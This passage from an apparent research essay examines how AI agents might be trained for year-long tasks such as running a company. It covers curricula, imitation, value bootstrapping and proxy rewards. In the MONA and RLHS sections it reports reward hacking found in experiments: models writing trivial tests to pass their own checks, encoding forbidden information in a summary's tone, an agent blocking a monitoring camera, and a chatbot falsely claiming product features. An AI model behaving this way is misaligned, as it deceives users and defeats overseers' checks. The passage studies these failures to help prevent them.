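The natural objection to all these results is that a few examples only bring out abilities the model already has from pretraining. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined this by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised its success rate on 120 competition problems from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then had the untrained model write the solutions, substituting the trained model's top-ranked token only where it differed from the untrained model's choice, which happened at about 4% of positions. This raised the untrained model's success rate to 18.44%, about 90% of the gain from training. Making the untrained model begin every answer with the word "Alright" produced 35% of the gain.

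The training still had a meaningful effect, because each replaced token influences everything the model writes afterwards, and the solutions became nearly twice as long. The researchers also tried to get the same gain without the trained model, by making the untrained one favour its own most probable solutions more strongly, or by inserting words such as "Wait" according to fixed rules. Neither worked nearly as well. The untrained model could carry out the good solutions but did not reliably switch to them at the right points. Zhang and colleagues say it is still an open question whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities, and cite earlier work in which untrained models caught up with trained ones when both had many attempts at each problem.

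Men and colleagues provide cleaner evidence, because they knew what their models had learned in pretraining. In one experiment, a teacher model graded every token of a student model's attempts at alchemy tasks, and the student's use of one style of planning rose from 27% to 47% of cases. The student did not use that style in livestock farming tasks, where the pretraining data had never included it. Other styles that the pretraining data had included for both alchemy and farming did carry over from one to the other.

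Developers can't easily tell whether pretraining has already taught the model to manage a company for a year. In mathematics, they can check for a hidden ability by having the model try the same problem 256 times and seeing whether it ever succeeds. Repeating a year of running a company this way is possible only in a simulation. The results of CEO-BENCH were not reassuring, but the models may have had abilities they did not use.

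If the model already has the ability and training only has to bring it out, the update might be as small as the 208 bits mentioned earlier. At the earlier illustrative rate of more than 500 company-years per bit, that would take more than 100,000 company-years, and probably several times as many, because real training does not use every bit. This very rough estimate is thousands of times smaller than the 650 million company-years that came from tying the number of long episodes to the size of the model. But a developer that could enrol only 10,000 companies at a time would still need at least ten year-long rounds.

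## Training on short tasks to get performance on long ones

A developer could avoid year-long rounds by training the assistant only on tasks that last minutes or hours and relying on the skill to carry over to longer ones. This would work if a long task were just a series of short ones and the assistant performed each of them reliably enough.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a task consists of n steps, each step succeeds with probability s regardless of earlier steps, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of completing the task is then sⁿ. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right completes it 90% of the time.

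| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically none | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

If a model gets each step right with probability s, the task length it completes half the time is about 0.69/(1 − s) steps, so raising s from 99% to 99.9% makes that length ten times greater. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* concludes that tests of single steps can hide progress, because such an improvement looks trivial in them. The paper also argues that models often fail at long versions of simple tasks because they make mistakes in execution, even when they can do the reasoning. In its experiments, models were given the plan and all the knowledge they needed,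 and the larger ones executed the plan correctly for far more turns.

If the formula were accurate, developers would hardly need long episodes. They could measure s on short tasks, raise it with quick feedback and calculate performance on long tasks.

### Where the formula fails

A model's accuracy on each step often depends on how long the task is. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) describes a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, that learned from correct examples to complete every four-step task, but then completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step ones. When the researchers supplied the correct earlier steps and asked for the next one, the model's accuracy on steps after the fourth was 68.8% in eight-step tasks and 50.4% in sixteen-step tasks. At 68.8% per step, it would get the last four steps of an eight-step task right 22% of the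 time, which is close to the observed 25%. Multiplying step accuracies therefore gave a reasonable estimate when they were measured on the eight-step tasks, whereas using the perfect accuracy from four-step tasks would have wrongly predicted that the model would complete them all.

Errors can also cause further errors. If the company assistant records a supplier's price incorrectly in March, every quote based on that price will be wrong. *SokoBench*, which tests models on simplified box-pushing puzzles, found that performance declined consistently once a solution needed more than 25 moves. The paper suggests that the models made errors they could not recover from.

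The formula underestimates the success rate of a model that can recover from its errors. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those errors. Then only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and the agent completes a 100-step task 90% of the time instead of 37%. Learning to repair errors would help it as much as cutting its error rate from 1% to 0.1%.

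Agents may need long examples to learn to recover from mistakes, because a short record of a task leaves little room for something to go wrong and get fixed. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on records of different lengths. The agent trained on the longest records, labelled 16K, persisted best on tasks that required recovery, but it also kept working when it should have stopped. It often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem and broke the script trying to fix it. On one text-editing task, it succeeded in three of eight attempts and took nearly twice as many turns as the agent trained on records half as long, which succeeded in five of eight. Eight attempts are too few to measure the difference in success reliably.

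Some skills matter mainly on long tasks. Chen and colleagues describe agents that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done or drift from their goal. Single-step tests reveal none of these failures, and training on single steps gives a model no practice at avoiding them.

### Tasks that differ only in length

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), like Hilton and colleagues, wanted to isolate the effect of length. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, they used tasks that required the same reasoning at every length and differed only in the number of actions needed. The tasks included Sudoku, where more empty cells require more moves; Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles out of a car's way; and web navigation. According to labindex's *horizon length*, an online note on the research, the main model was again Qwen3-1.7B.

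Longer tasks made reinforcement learning unstable even though the individual decisions were no harder. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary on the website of a research search tool, describes steady improvement on short tasks and sudden collapse on long ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the instability to problems with exploration and credit assignment. Exploration suffers because a model that rarely gets every move right rarely earns a reward. Credit assignment suffers because training on a failure at the fiftieth move also makes the 49 correct moves before it less likely.

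Both remedies they tested reduce the number of decisions between an action and its feedback. One lets the model bundle several moves into a single action, such as filling three Sudoku cells at once. According to WisPaper, this worked better when the model chose how many moves to bundle than when the number was fixed. The other divides the task into subgoals, such as completing one of the nine 3×3 blocks, and rewards the model for each. Both made training more stable. Artificially lengthening the tasks again during training eventually caused a collapse, according to labindex, which is good evidence that the number of decisions was responsible for the instability.

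The models also showed horizon generalisation, meaning they succeeded on tasks with more steps than any in their training. In WisPaper's example, models trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could still solve puzzles with 45. The compounding formula explains why. A model that fills 98% of cells correctly would solve a 30-cell puzzle 55% of the time and a 45-cell puzzle 40% of the time. If practice on 30-cell puzzles raised its accuracy per cell to 99.5%, it would solve 45-cell puzzles 80% of the time without having trained on any.

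Sudoku suits this approach especially well. After 15 correct moves, a puzzle with 45 empty cells has 30 left, so the model has already practised the remaining two-thirds. The board also stays the same size and shows everything needed to choose the next move. In the tasks that the model trained on four steps failed, material from earlier steps accumulated, so late steps may have looked unlike anything it had practised. Men and colleagues' models, which solved no long tasks after training only on short examples, also had to plan how to use the product of one step in another.

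A year at a company probably resembles those tasks more than Sudoku. By November, the assistant must handle contracts, promises and unhappy customers that did not exist in January, so its work is not just January's work with fewer months left. It may also need new skills, such as preparing annual accounts or renegotiating a loan. According to WisPaper, the models in the Sudoku experiments could handle longer puzzles but struggled with puzzles that required a technique they had not learned.

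Another way to reduce the credit-assignment problem is to change the training method. *Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with evolution strategies on Sudoku puzzles with 5, 10 or 15 empty cells. Policy gradients get noisier as the number of steps grows, as in the digit experiment. Evolution strategies avoid this by crediting the final reward to a single alteration of the model's parameters, however many actions follow. Both approaches performed similarly on the shorter puzzles. At 15 empty cells, evolution strategies solved 12.5 percentage points more than the best version of the main reinforcement learning method, or about four puzzles in a small test set of 32. The advantage disappears if every altered copy fails, because no copy has then done better than another.

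### A condition for carrying over

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* gives a theoretical account of when success on nearby goals extends to distant ones. It rests on a property called invariance to planning, which a policy has if it takes the same action whether it is told to reach the distant goal or an intermediate point on the best route there. A driver going from Paris to Rome might pass through Lyon. If she takes the same road out of Paris when told "Rome" as when told "Lyon", and can reliably drive from one city to the next, she can get to Rome without having practised the whole trip. The formal proof extends this argument step by step to more distant goals.

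A policy needs competence on short trips as well as invariance. The paper gives the example of a policy that acts at random, which is perfectly invariant because it ignores its instructions but doesn't reliably reach its goals. According to the paper, practical systems are also likely to achieve only partial horizon generalisation. By its measure, a policy that generalises for one goal in ten reaches only 12.5% farther than one that doesn't generalise.

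The company assistant would need to know which intermediate goals lead to a good year. A full order book after the first week looks like one, but the assistant can fill it by offering discounts that hurt the company later. Anyone can check on a map that Lyon is on the way to Rome, but nobody can be sure which first week leads to the best results in December. The assistant could therefore become very good at reaching the wrong intermediate goals.

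### Chaining short problems together

Developers can also make long tasks out of short ones. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) links school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. In the paper's example, the first problem is to find what someone earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour, and the answer is $10. The second is about saving for a wallet that costs ten times that amount, and its answer is $5. The third is to find how many pages a man writes in a year if he sends letters of that many pages to two friends twice a week, and its answer is 1,040. Because a program can compute the final answer, the model can train on an outcome-only reward, given once for that answer.

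Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small language model, on a curriculum that began with single problems for 200 updates, then moved to chains of two, and so on up to five. Each stage used only 200 examples. They trained a comparison model with the same amount of computation, but only on single problems. The prediction in the table below assumes that the original model solves each problem in a chain as reliably as it solves a problem on its own.

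| Problems in chain | Prediction for original model | Original model | Trained on single problems | Trained on the curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 82.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 68.5% | 35.1% | 37.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 56.7% | 20.1% | 21.4% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 47.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 38.9% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 22.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

The original model did far worse on chains than the compounding formula predicts. Practice on single problems barely helped, and the model had to practise chains to get better at them. Motwani and colleagues conclude that chains require separate skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results, but part of the difficulty may be the unfamiliar format, in which a wallet's price appears as "10 × Answer #1".

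Practice on shorter chains carried over to the next length. Training on chains of up to three problems raised a model's success on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, which gave it more successes to learn from in the next stage. The practice carried over less well to much longer chains. The model that finished the curriculum solved only 2.2% of eight-problem chains, although the formula would predict about 30% from its accuracy on single problems.

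The order of training also seems to matter. A model trained only on chains of five ended with 1.5% success on them, lower than before training, probably because it so rarely got a reward. Mixing all five lengths evenly from the start was even worse on shorter chains, reducing success on chains of two from 35.1% to 12.7%. Such a large drop is surprising because the mixture included plenty of easy problems. This run may have gone wrong, so it is weak evidence against mixing lengths in general.

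The curriculum also improved results on harder tests with no explicit chains. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 64.2% to 69.2%, compared with 66.2% after ordinary training on single problems. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, but the competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is fewer than two additional correct answers. Success on a set of logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while geometry got slightly worse. Progress continued for up to five times as many training steps with the curriculum as with ordinary training, which may account for part of the curriculum's advantage on these tests.

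Motwani and colleagues also claim that the model learned new abilities. They gave it and the original model 128 attempts at each chain of six, seven or eight problems, to reveal abilities that appear only occasionally, and the trained model solved more chains. Ordinary training on single problems gave no lasting advantage in this test. A lead after 128 attempts is better evidence of a new skill than a higher score on one attempt, but the original model could still have the ability and show it too rarely to be detected.

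### The claimed exponential saving

The same paper argues mathematically that a curriculum needs far fewer attempts than training on full-length tasks from the start. With an outcome-only reward, the clarity of the training signal is proportional to the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a 50-step task about once in 70,000 attempts. Each additional step reduces the success rate by a fifth, so the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with the length of the task.

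In the curriculum, the model masters one step before training adds the next. To complete all 50 steps half the time, it must get each step right about 98.6% of the time, because 0.986⁵⁰ is roughly 0.5. By then the model usually reaches the newest step, so most attempts provide evidence about that step. The number of attempts needed for an update grows only in proportion to task length, and the total number grows polynomially. The paper finds the same saving when training rewards every correct step, so a curriculum with one final reward can in theory match step-by-step supervision.

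This result depends on several assumptions:

- Each step depends on a general skill shared by all steps and a separate skill needed only at that point in the task, and the two are stored in different parameters.
- The model does not forget earlier steps while learning later ones.
- The training signal does not fade too quickly as the model approaches mastery of a step.
- The developer can stop the task after any number of steps and check whether everything up to that point is correct.

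The experiment did not satisfy the mastery condition, because each stage ended after 200 updates whether or not the model had mastered it. To have a 50% chance of completing five problems, the model would have needed about 87% accuracy at each position. Its success rate on chains of two was only 68% of its rate on single problems. The results show that a curriculum helped in practice, but they do not test the claimed exponential saving.

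The last assumption is the hardest to meet for the company assistant. A developer can end an episode after one month and look at the company's accounts, but the accounts won't show whether that month's decisions were right. The curriculum also has to reach the full length eventually. h1 trained its model for 200 updates at each stage. If the assistant trained for that many updates on year-long episodes, that stage alone would take 200 years. A curriculum reduces the number of attempts, which is most useful when each attempt takes a lot of computation and the results come back quickly.

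Motwani and colleagues also tested whether short examples could replace some of the long ones. They compared curricula with the same total number of examples but different proportions of each length, and trained the model at each stage until it stopped improving. Moderately favouring short examples gave about the same final accuracy as using equal numbers of each length, but required more computation. They found a similar tradeoff in a simpler experiment with multiplication. A developer with few long examples could therefore get more out of them by training for longer, provided it had enough to teach the skills that short ones don't. The researchers limited the long examples on purpose, and could have generated as many as they liked.

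### Borrowing long attempts from a stronger model

*KLong* also used a curriculum, but first trained its model to imitate a stronger one. The researchers collected thousands of attempts by Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet to reproduce published AI research, discarded the poor ones, and trained a 106-billion-parameter model on the rest.

The attempts were too long for the model to process at once, so the researchers cut them into overlapping pieces. Each piece began with the task description and the part in which the agent read the research paper, followed by a later stretch of its work. This overcame a limit on how much text the model can take in, which Chen and colleagues distinguish from the number of steps a task requires. At least one piece had to cover the final hours of the work so that the model could learn what an agent does late in a long task without ever processing a complete attempt.

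After this training, the model took an average of 733 turns per task instead of 115 and worked for almost nine hours instead of one and a half. Its score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research, rose from 38.6 to 55.9. Reinforcement learning with time limits of two, four and then six hours raised it further, to 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6. The paper credits the longer limits for the later gains. But if each stage continued from the previous one, as the paper describes, the six-hour model had also trained more, so the comparison can't separate the effect of longer limits from the effect of more training.

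Imitation therefore accounts for about 70% of the total gain, and the model learned most of its long-horizon behaviour from Claude, which scored 69.8 on the same test. Imitating a stronger model is a sensible way for a smaller developer to save money. It doesn't help the developer of the strongest model, who has no better model to imitate, and it doesn't explain how Claude acquired the skill. A developer also couldn't copy examples of good year-long company management from a model that has never managed a company for a year.

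The reinforcement learning stages also relied on partial credit. A grading model checks a reproduction against a detailed list of requirements, so an attempt that stops after two hours can earn points for what it completed. These stages brought only small gains on other kinds of work. The final model fixed 314 of 500 software problems, compared with 304 for the model trained by imitation alone. It completed 8 of 48 difficult command-line tasks, up from 7, and solved 23 of 300 security problems, up from 15.

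### Learning from one's own composed work

A developer without a stronger model can try to make one from the model it has. One way is to repeat expert iteration. In each round, the improved model searches for still better answers, then learns to produce them directly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It searched through possible continuations before each move, learned to predict which moves the search would select, and used those predictions to improve later searches.

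Iterated distillation and amplification, a scheme proposed by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, applies a similar idea to tasks that no single copy of a model can handle. In amplification, many copies divide up the task, solve the parts and combine the answers. In distillation, a single model learns to reproduce what the group did. Copies of this new model can then form a more capable group. If each cycle doubled the length of the work the model could do, eleven cycles would extend it from one hour to about 2,000 hours, roughly a person's working year.

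The scheme depends on being able to divide the task and recognise a good result. Motwani and colleagues could do both because they built their chains from separate questions with known answers. Dividing a real project may be a large part of the difficulty, as Cotra argued about six-month software projects. Mistakes can also accumulate over the cycles. If a group produces a plausible but poor plan and nobody notices, the next model learns to write such plans by itself, and its copies will build on them.

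To apply this to the company, 52 copies of the model could each plan one week, while other copies checked that the plans fitted together. This might produce a better plan than one copy would write in a single attempt. One check could cover how customers will react in spring to a discount in January, and the model may well have learned in pretraining that customers tend to wait for the next discount. Distillation would then train the assistant to consider this without being prompted. But if the model has not learned how customers in this particular trade behave, and its supervisors do not know either, adding more copies will not provide that information. The supervisors would have to offer the discount and wait until spring to see how customers react.

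### METR's measurements

The time horizons of commercial models have grown quickly, which might suggest that skills from short training carry over to long tasks. METR's estimates rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. That is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a slower average since 2019 of one doubling every seven months. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the latest figure is a lower limit.

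This growth suggests that models don't need months of feedback to do tasks that take a person hours, but it is much weaker evidence that training on short tasks was enough. The companies have mostly not disclosed how long their training episodes are, and may have trained on tasks as long as METR's. During the same three years they built larger models, improved their methods and spent far more on reinforcement learning, so the measurements can't isolate the effect of any one change.

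Models usually work faster than people, so disclosing the length of training episodes in hours would not show whether performance transfers from short tasks to long ones either. If a model needs one hour for a task that takes a person 16, the whole task fits into a one-hour training episode. The model's time horizon could then reach 16 hours without any transfer from shorter tasks. To test for transfer, a developer would have to report how long the longest task in its training data takes a person, then measure the model on much longer tasks that require similar skills.

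A model with a 16-hour time horizon succeeds only half the time on tasks of that length. If errors struck at a constant rate and each one ruined the task, the same model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes. It would have almost no chance of completing 2,000 hours of work, about a working year, without such an error. Its time horizon would have to double seven more times for that chance to reach 50%. Real agents can recover from some errors, and a company can survive many of them, so this calculation probably understates what a model could do over a year. But METR's tasks are self-contained, so they provide little evidence about how much recovery would help in a company that changes in response to the agent's earlier decisions.

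Growth in human task time need not bring growth in other kinds of length. Vending-Bench, for example, is long mainly because it involves many simple decisions, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that its runs exceed 20 million tokens. The lease advice falls well within a 16-hour horizon, but its result takes a year to arrive.

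## Substitutes for an outcome that has not arrived yet

A developer that can't wait a year for the lease's result can train the assistant on a proxy outcome, an early measurement or judgement used in place of the later result. The proxy could be the model's own prediction of the year's profit, the owner's opinion of the advice, a simulated year or a formula based on the first month's sales. Any of these would allow many rounds of learning a year. But training the assistant to score well on a forecast can make an otherwise minor error in that forecast matter a great deal.

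### Learning from the model's own later predictions

Value bootstrapping requires a model that predicts how much reward is still to come. After each step, training moves the model's previous prediction towards a newer one, which draws on slightly more information. The standard method is the temporal-difference update:

V(now) ← V(now) + α × [r + γ × V(next) − V(now)]

V(now) and V(next) are the predictions before and after the step, and r is the reward received during it. γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and α sets how far V(now) moves.

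Suppose that at the end of March the model predicts that the company will earn $100,000 over the rest of the year. The company earns $5,000 in April, and the model then predicts another $110,000. The total of $115,000 is $15,000 more than the March prediction. With a discount factor γ of 1 and a learning rate α of 0.1, the update raises the March prediction by a tenth of that gap, to $101,500. The developer can also reinforce what the assistant did in April, because the company's prospects seem to have improved. The developer can do both on 1 May, eight months before the year ends.

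Any error in the newer prediction carries over into the update. If the assistant offered deep discounts in April and the model has not learned that customers will wait for the next ones, it will predict high sales for the rest of the year. Training will then reinforce the discounts, and only the later months' sales can correct the error.

Errors can also build up, because each prediction is trained on another prediction. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether more data solves this problem. They trained simulated robots to move cubes, solve button puzzles and walk through a maze, using only recorded behaviour. The largest dataset for each task contained a billion single-step transitions, 1,000 times the usual amount. None of the four standard methods they tried could solve all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the hardest cube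 task. Enlarging the model 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, was not enough either.

The researchers looked for the cause in a simpler task, a combination lock with 256 to 4,096 positions. At each position, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start, so the agent has to memorise the right one. They compared the one-step update with a version that adds up the actual rewards over 64 steps before relying on a prediction. As the lock got longer, the one-step version's performance fell faster. Its predictions matched their own training targets about as closely as the other version's did, but they were much less accurate, especially at positions far from the end of the task. Changing the model's size and the training settings helped little.

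The error in the company's forecast would also depend on the number of links in the chain. If each link overstated future profit by $100, a chain of daily predictions would overstate the year's profit by $36,500 in January, while a chain of monthly predictions would overstate it by $1,200. But monthly predictions require a longer wait between updates, and each may contain a larger error.

Longer steps also improved results on many of the robot tasks, with the same data and networks of the same size. On others, the model did better when it first chose a subgoal and then the actions to reach it. Only SHARSA, a method from Park and colleagues that combines both ideas, made real progress on all four tasks, and it did not master them even with a billion transitions. These experiments used fairly small networks and rewards that were always correct, so they provide only indirect evidence about language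 models. They suggest that more data alone won't make a long chain of predictions reliable.

### Asking people what they expect

People can predict the outcome instead. An owner who knows that customers wait for discounts can rate a discount low on the day the assistant proposes it. A reward model trained on such ratings can replace the owner as rater. Cotra suggested training a customer service assistant this way and expected it to be a short-horizon task, since most calls last a few minutes and a good reply rarely depends on how the call will end. The same method could cover a longer horizon if the raters considered effects over the following year.

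The developer could also train the reward model on real year-end results. This might take far less data than training the assistant on them directly, because the reward model only has to recognise good work. By Cotra's formula, a reward model with a billion parameters would need roughly 27 billion data points, or one for every 24,000 in her central case. That is still far too many if each one is a company-year, so most of the saving would have to come from what the reward model already learned in pretraining. Once trained, it could score any number of weeks at almost no cost. But it would have learned from the results of older versions of the assistant, so it might misjudge a strategy that none of them had tried.

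Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training on foresight alone. They worked mainly on a safety problem called reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developer would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action if it leads to high rewards later, including rewards the model gets by interfering with its own evaluation. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, favours an action only for the reward it receives at that step:

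reward = immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects. The overseer gives it without seeing the outcome, so the developer doesn't have to wait for one. The company assistant would receive a reward for its lease advice as soon as the owner had thought the advice over, and the shop's later accounts would not be used in its training.

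They compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It received a reward for correct tests, but not for thorough ones. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests that poor code could pass. The model trained with MONA had lower measured rewards, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.
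- A language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to accept or reject the loan. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and used that difference in its decision. With MONA it did about as well as possible without using nationality.
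- An agent in a small grid world had to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera's view and score twice, but training with MONA did not.

The third experiment also tested the effect of poor foresight by adding random errors to the approval. With these errors, the agent failed to complete the task more often. Letting it optimise over a few more steps restored good performance without reward hacking, even when the errors were large. But optimising over too many steps brought the hacking back.

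Hacking also returned when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used its result as the approval for the summary. The model being trained learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, which influenced the fixed copy. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on the results of carrying it out.

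These experiments are a limited test of foresight because the language models' tasks had only two steps, and the approval came from programs and other models, not from people predicting distant events. The method's inventors also acknowledge two weaknesses. A model can still learn to make a bad action look good to the overseer, and it won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. For example, if the owner thinks the friendly but unprofitable client is worth keeping, the assistant will learn to keep him.

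Better overseers would reduce the second problem. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a developer could commission a research project or open a prediction market, in which people bet on what will happen. They also note that evaluating a plan is easier than devising and carrying it out, so an owner might approve of a good contract she would never have thought of. They don't recommend the method for current systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking.

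### Showing raters a simulated outcome

Raters' expectations can also depend on what the model has just told them. A shopper who believes a chatbot's false claim about a television will be satisfied until the television arrives. *RLHS* tries to prevent this by simulating what happens next and showing the rater the result before asking for a rating.

The main experiments used an imaginary shop. The chatbot could see the features and prices of three products. The customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about it. A larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy, simulated the result and judged which of two chatbots had given better service. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training. They also calculated a "true utility" for each customer, which was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that did not meet the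 requirement. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

When the chatbot was trained on ratings given before the outcome, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the ratings came after the simulated outcome, both measures improved. The 200-participant human study described earlier compared two chatbots, one trained each way.

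| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots look about equally good if you read only the first row. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can mislead, at least when customers can't check what a chatbot tells them.

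The paper argues that the method works even with an imperfect simulator. The simulator produces the outcome without using what the chatbot said, so the chatbot has no incentive to deceive the rater with an overly favorable picture. But the chatbot will still learn whatever the simulator gets wrong. In the shop, the simulator only had to determine whether a product met a known requirement. A simulator for the company assistant would have to predict how thousands of customers would react to a discount over the following year. If its simulated customers forgot every discount within a week, the assistant would learn to offer discounts constantly. The paper acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture long processes with many stages.

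Farquhar and colleagues object to this approach because it ties the reward to outcomes, which a model can learn to manipulate over several steps. They think it is safer to train on raters' foresight and use other methods to stop models from misleading the raters. Their loan experiment supports the objection, but the shopping experiments show that raters can fail to foresee how a single purchase will turn out. A developer would have to judge whether its assistant could more easily fool the owner or exploit the simulator.

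### Estimating long-run effects from early measurements

Economists face a similar problem when they want to know how a school programme affects earnings decades later. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction of the final result. Their method needs two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that is too recent to have final results, and the other contains early measurements and final results for people outside the experiment. The method has three steps:

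1. Use the older data to estimate the average final result for each combination of early measurements and starting characteristics. This estimate is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's average.

Suppose that, in other companies' records, each additional repeat order in the first month is associated with $300 more profit over the year, and each additional complaint with $200 less. If a new version of the assistant leads to 20 more repeat orders and 5 more complaints than the old one, the estimated effect on the year's profit is 20 × $300 − 5 × $200, or $5,000.

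The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the early measurements capture the treatment's whole effect on the final result. Among companies with the same starting position, repeat orders and complaints, knowing which version of the assistant a company used must not help to predict its profit. Discounts could easily violate this assumption. They increase repeat orders in the first month but also lead customers to wait for the next discount, which neither measurement captures. The method also assumes that the experiment assigned its treatment fairly, and that early measurements predict the final result equally well in both sets of data.

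Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California in the 1980s. In Riverside, the programme randomly assigned 4,405 people to a treatment group and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers followed them for nine years. Over that period, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. To see whether they could have predicted this effect earlier, Athey and colleagues built an index from the records of 13,725 people at three other sites. They compared it with the simplest alternative, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

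| Length of early data | Average effect so far | Estimate from the index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 6 years | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

After 18 months, the index was already close to the nine-year result. The simple average was much too high because the programme's effect was large at first and then faded.

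The index's advantage was less clear for earnings. The programme raised them by $249 a quarter over the nine years, with a standard error of about $83. After 18 months, the index gave $239 and the simple average $327, both well within the margin of error. After nine months, the simple average of $261 was closer to the nine-year figure than the index's $155.

Because Athey and colleagues had the full results, they could check their assumptions. Surrogacy clearly failed with nine months of data or less but held fairly well with 18 months. The assumption that the sites were comparable failed even with 18 months, although the difference was small. Without assuming surrogacy, the 18 months of data were compatible with any effect on employment from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so the accurate estimate depended on an assumption that nobody could have verified without waiting for later results. Athey and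 colleagues hope that researchers will build a library of indices that have worked in past studies, so that later studies can rely on them.

A surrogate index is easier to use for estimating a treatment's effect than for training. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to learn a rule for targeting customers, then checked the rule against 18 months of actual revenue. From the second month on, the index's estimate of the treatment's effect was indistinguishable from the one based on actual revenue. Rules learned directly from the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. The rule based on the index performed similarly to one learned from the full 18 months of revenue, but the comparison had too little data to exclude a meaningful difference.

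Recommender systems offer more experience with delayed outcomes, because their operators run thousands of experiments a year and most last only a few weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. In one case, Facebook removed some quality terms from the formula that ranked the posts shown to a random group of users. The terms that mattered most had targeted clickbait and low-quality pages full of advertising. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active. A system trained on one month's activity would have learned to show more clickbait.

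Most of the experts thought such reversals were rare. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues that the benefit of running more experiments outweighs the occasional wrong decision. But two months is much shorter than a year, and Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce. They also list areas where reversals are more common, including pricing, content quality and attempts to get more money from online game players. A company assistant that sets prices would often work in one of these areas.

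### Learning from past records

The long-run results of many past actions are already known. A developer can collect forecasting questions that have since been resolved, such as whether a company would go bankrupt within a year, and give the model only the information that was available when the year began. The developer can score each answer immediately, so the model can get feedback on thousands of one-year forecasts in an afternoon. A common measure is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counting a bankruptcy as 1 and survival as 0. A model that predicts a 30% chance of bankruptcy receives a penalty of 0.09 if the company survived and 0.49 if it went bankrupt.

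The answers must not appear in the model's pretraining text, or the model can remember them. This restores part of the delay. If the text ends in June, a one-year question that opens in July won't have an answer until the following July. A developer can avoid the delay by training a model only on older text, but that model will know less about the present.

Predicting events also differs from knowing what one's own actions would cause. Suppose a developer has records of 240 companies, half of which closed a branch.

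| | Survived after closing a branch | Survived without closing one |
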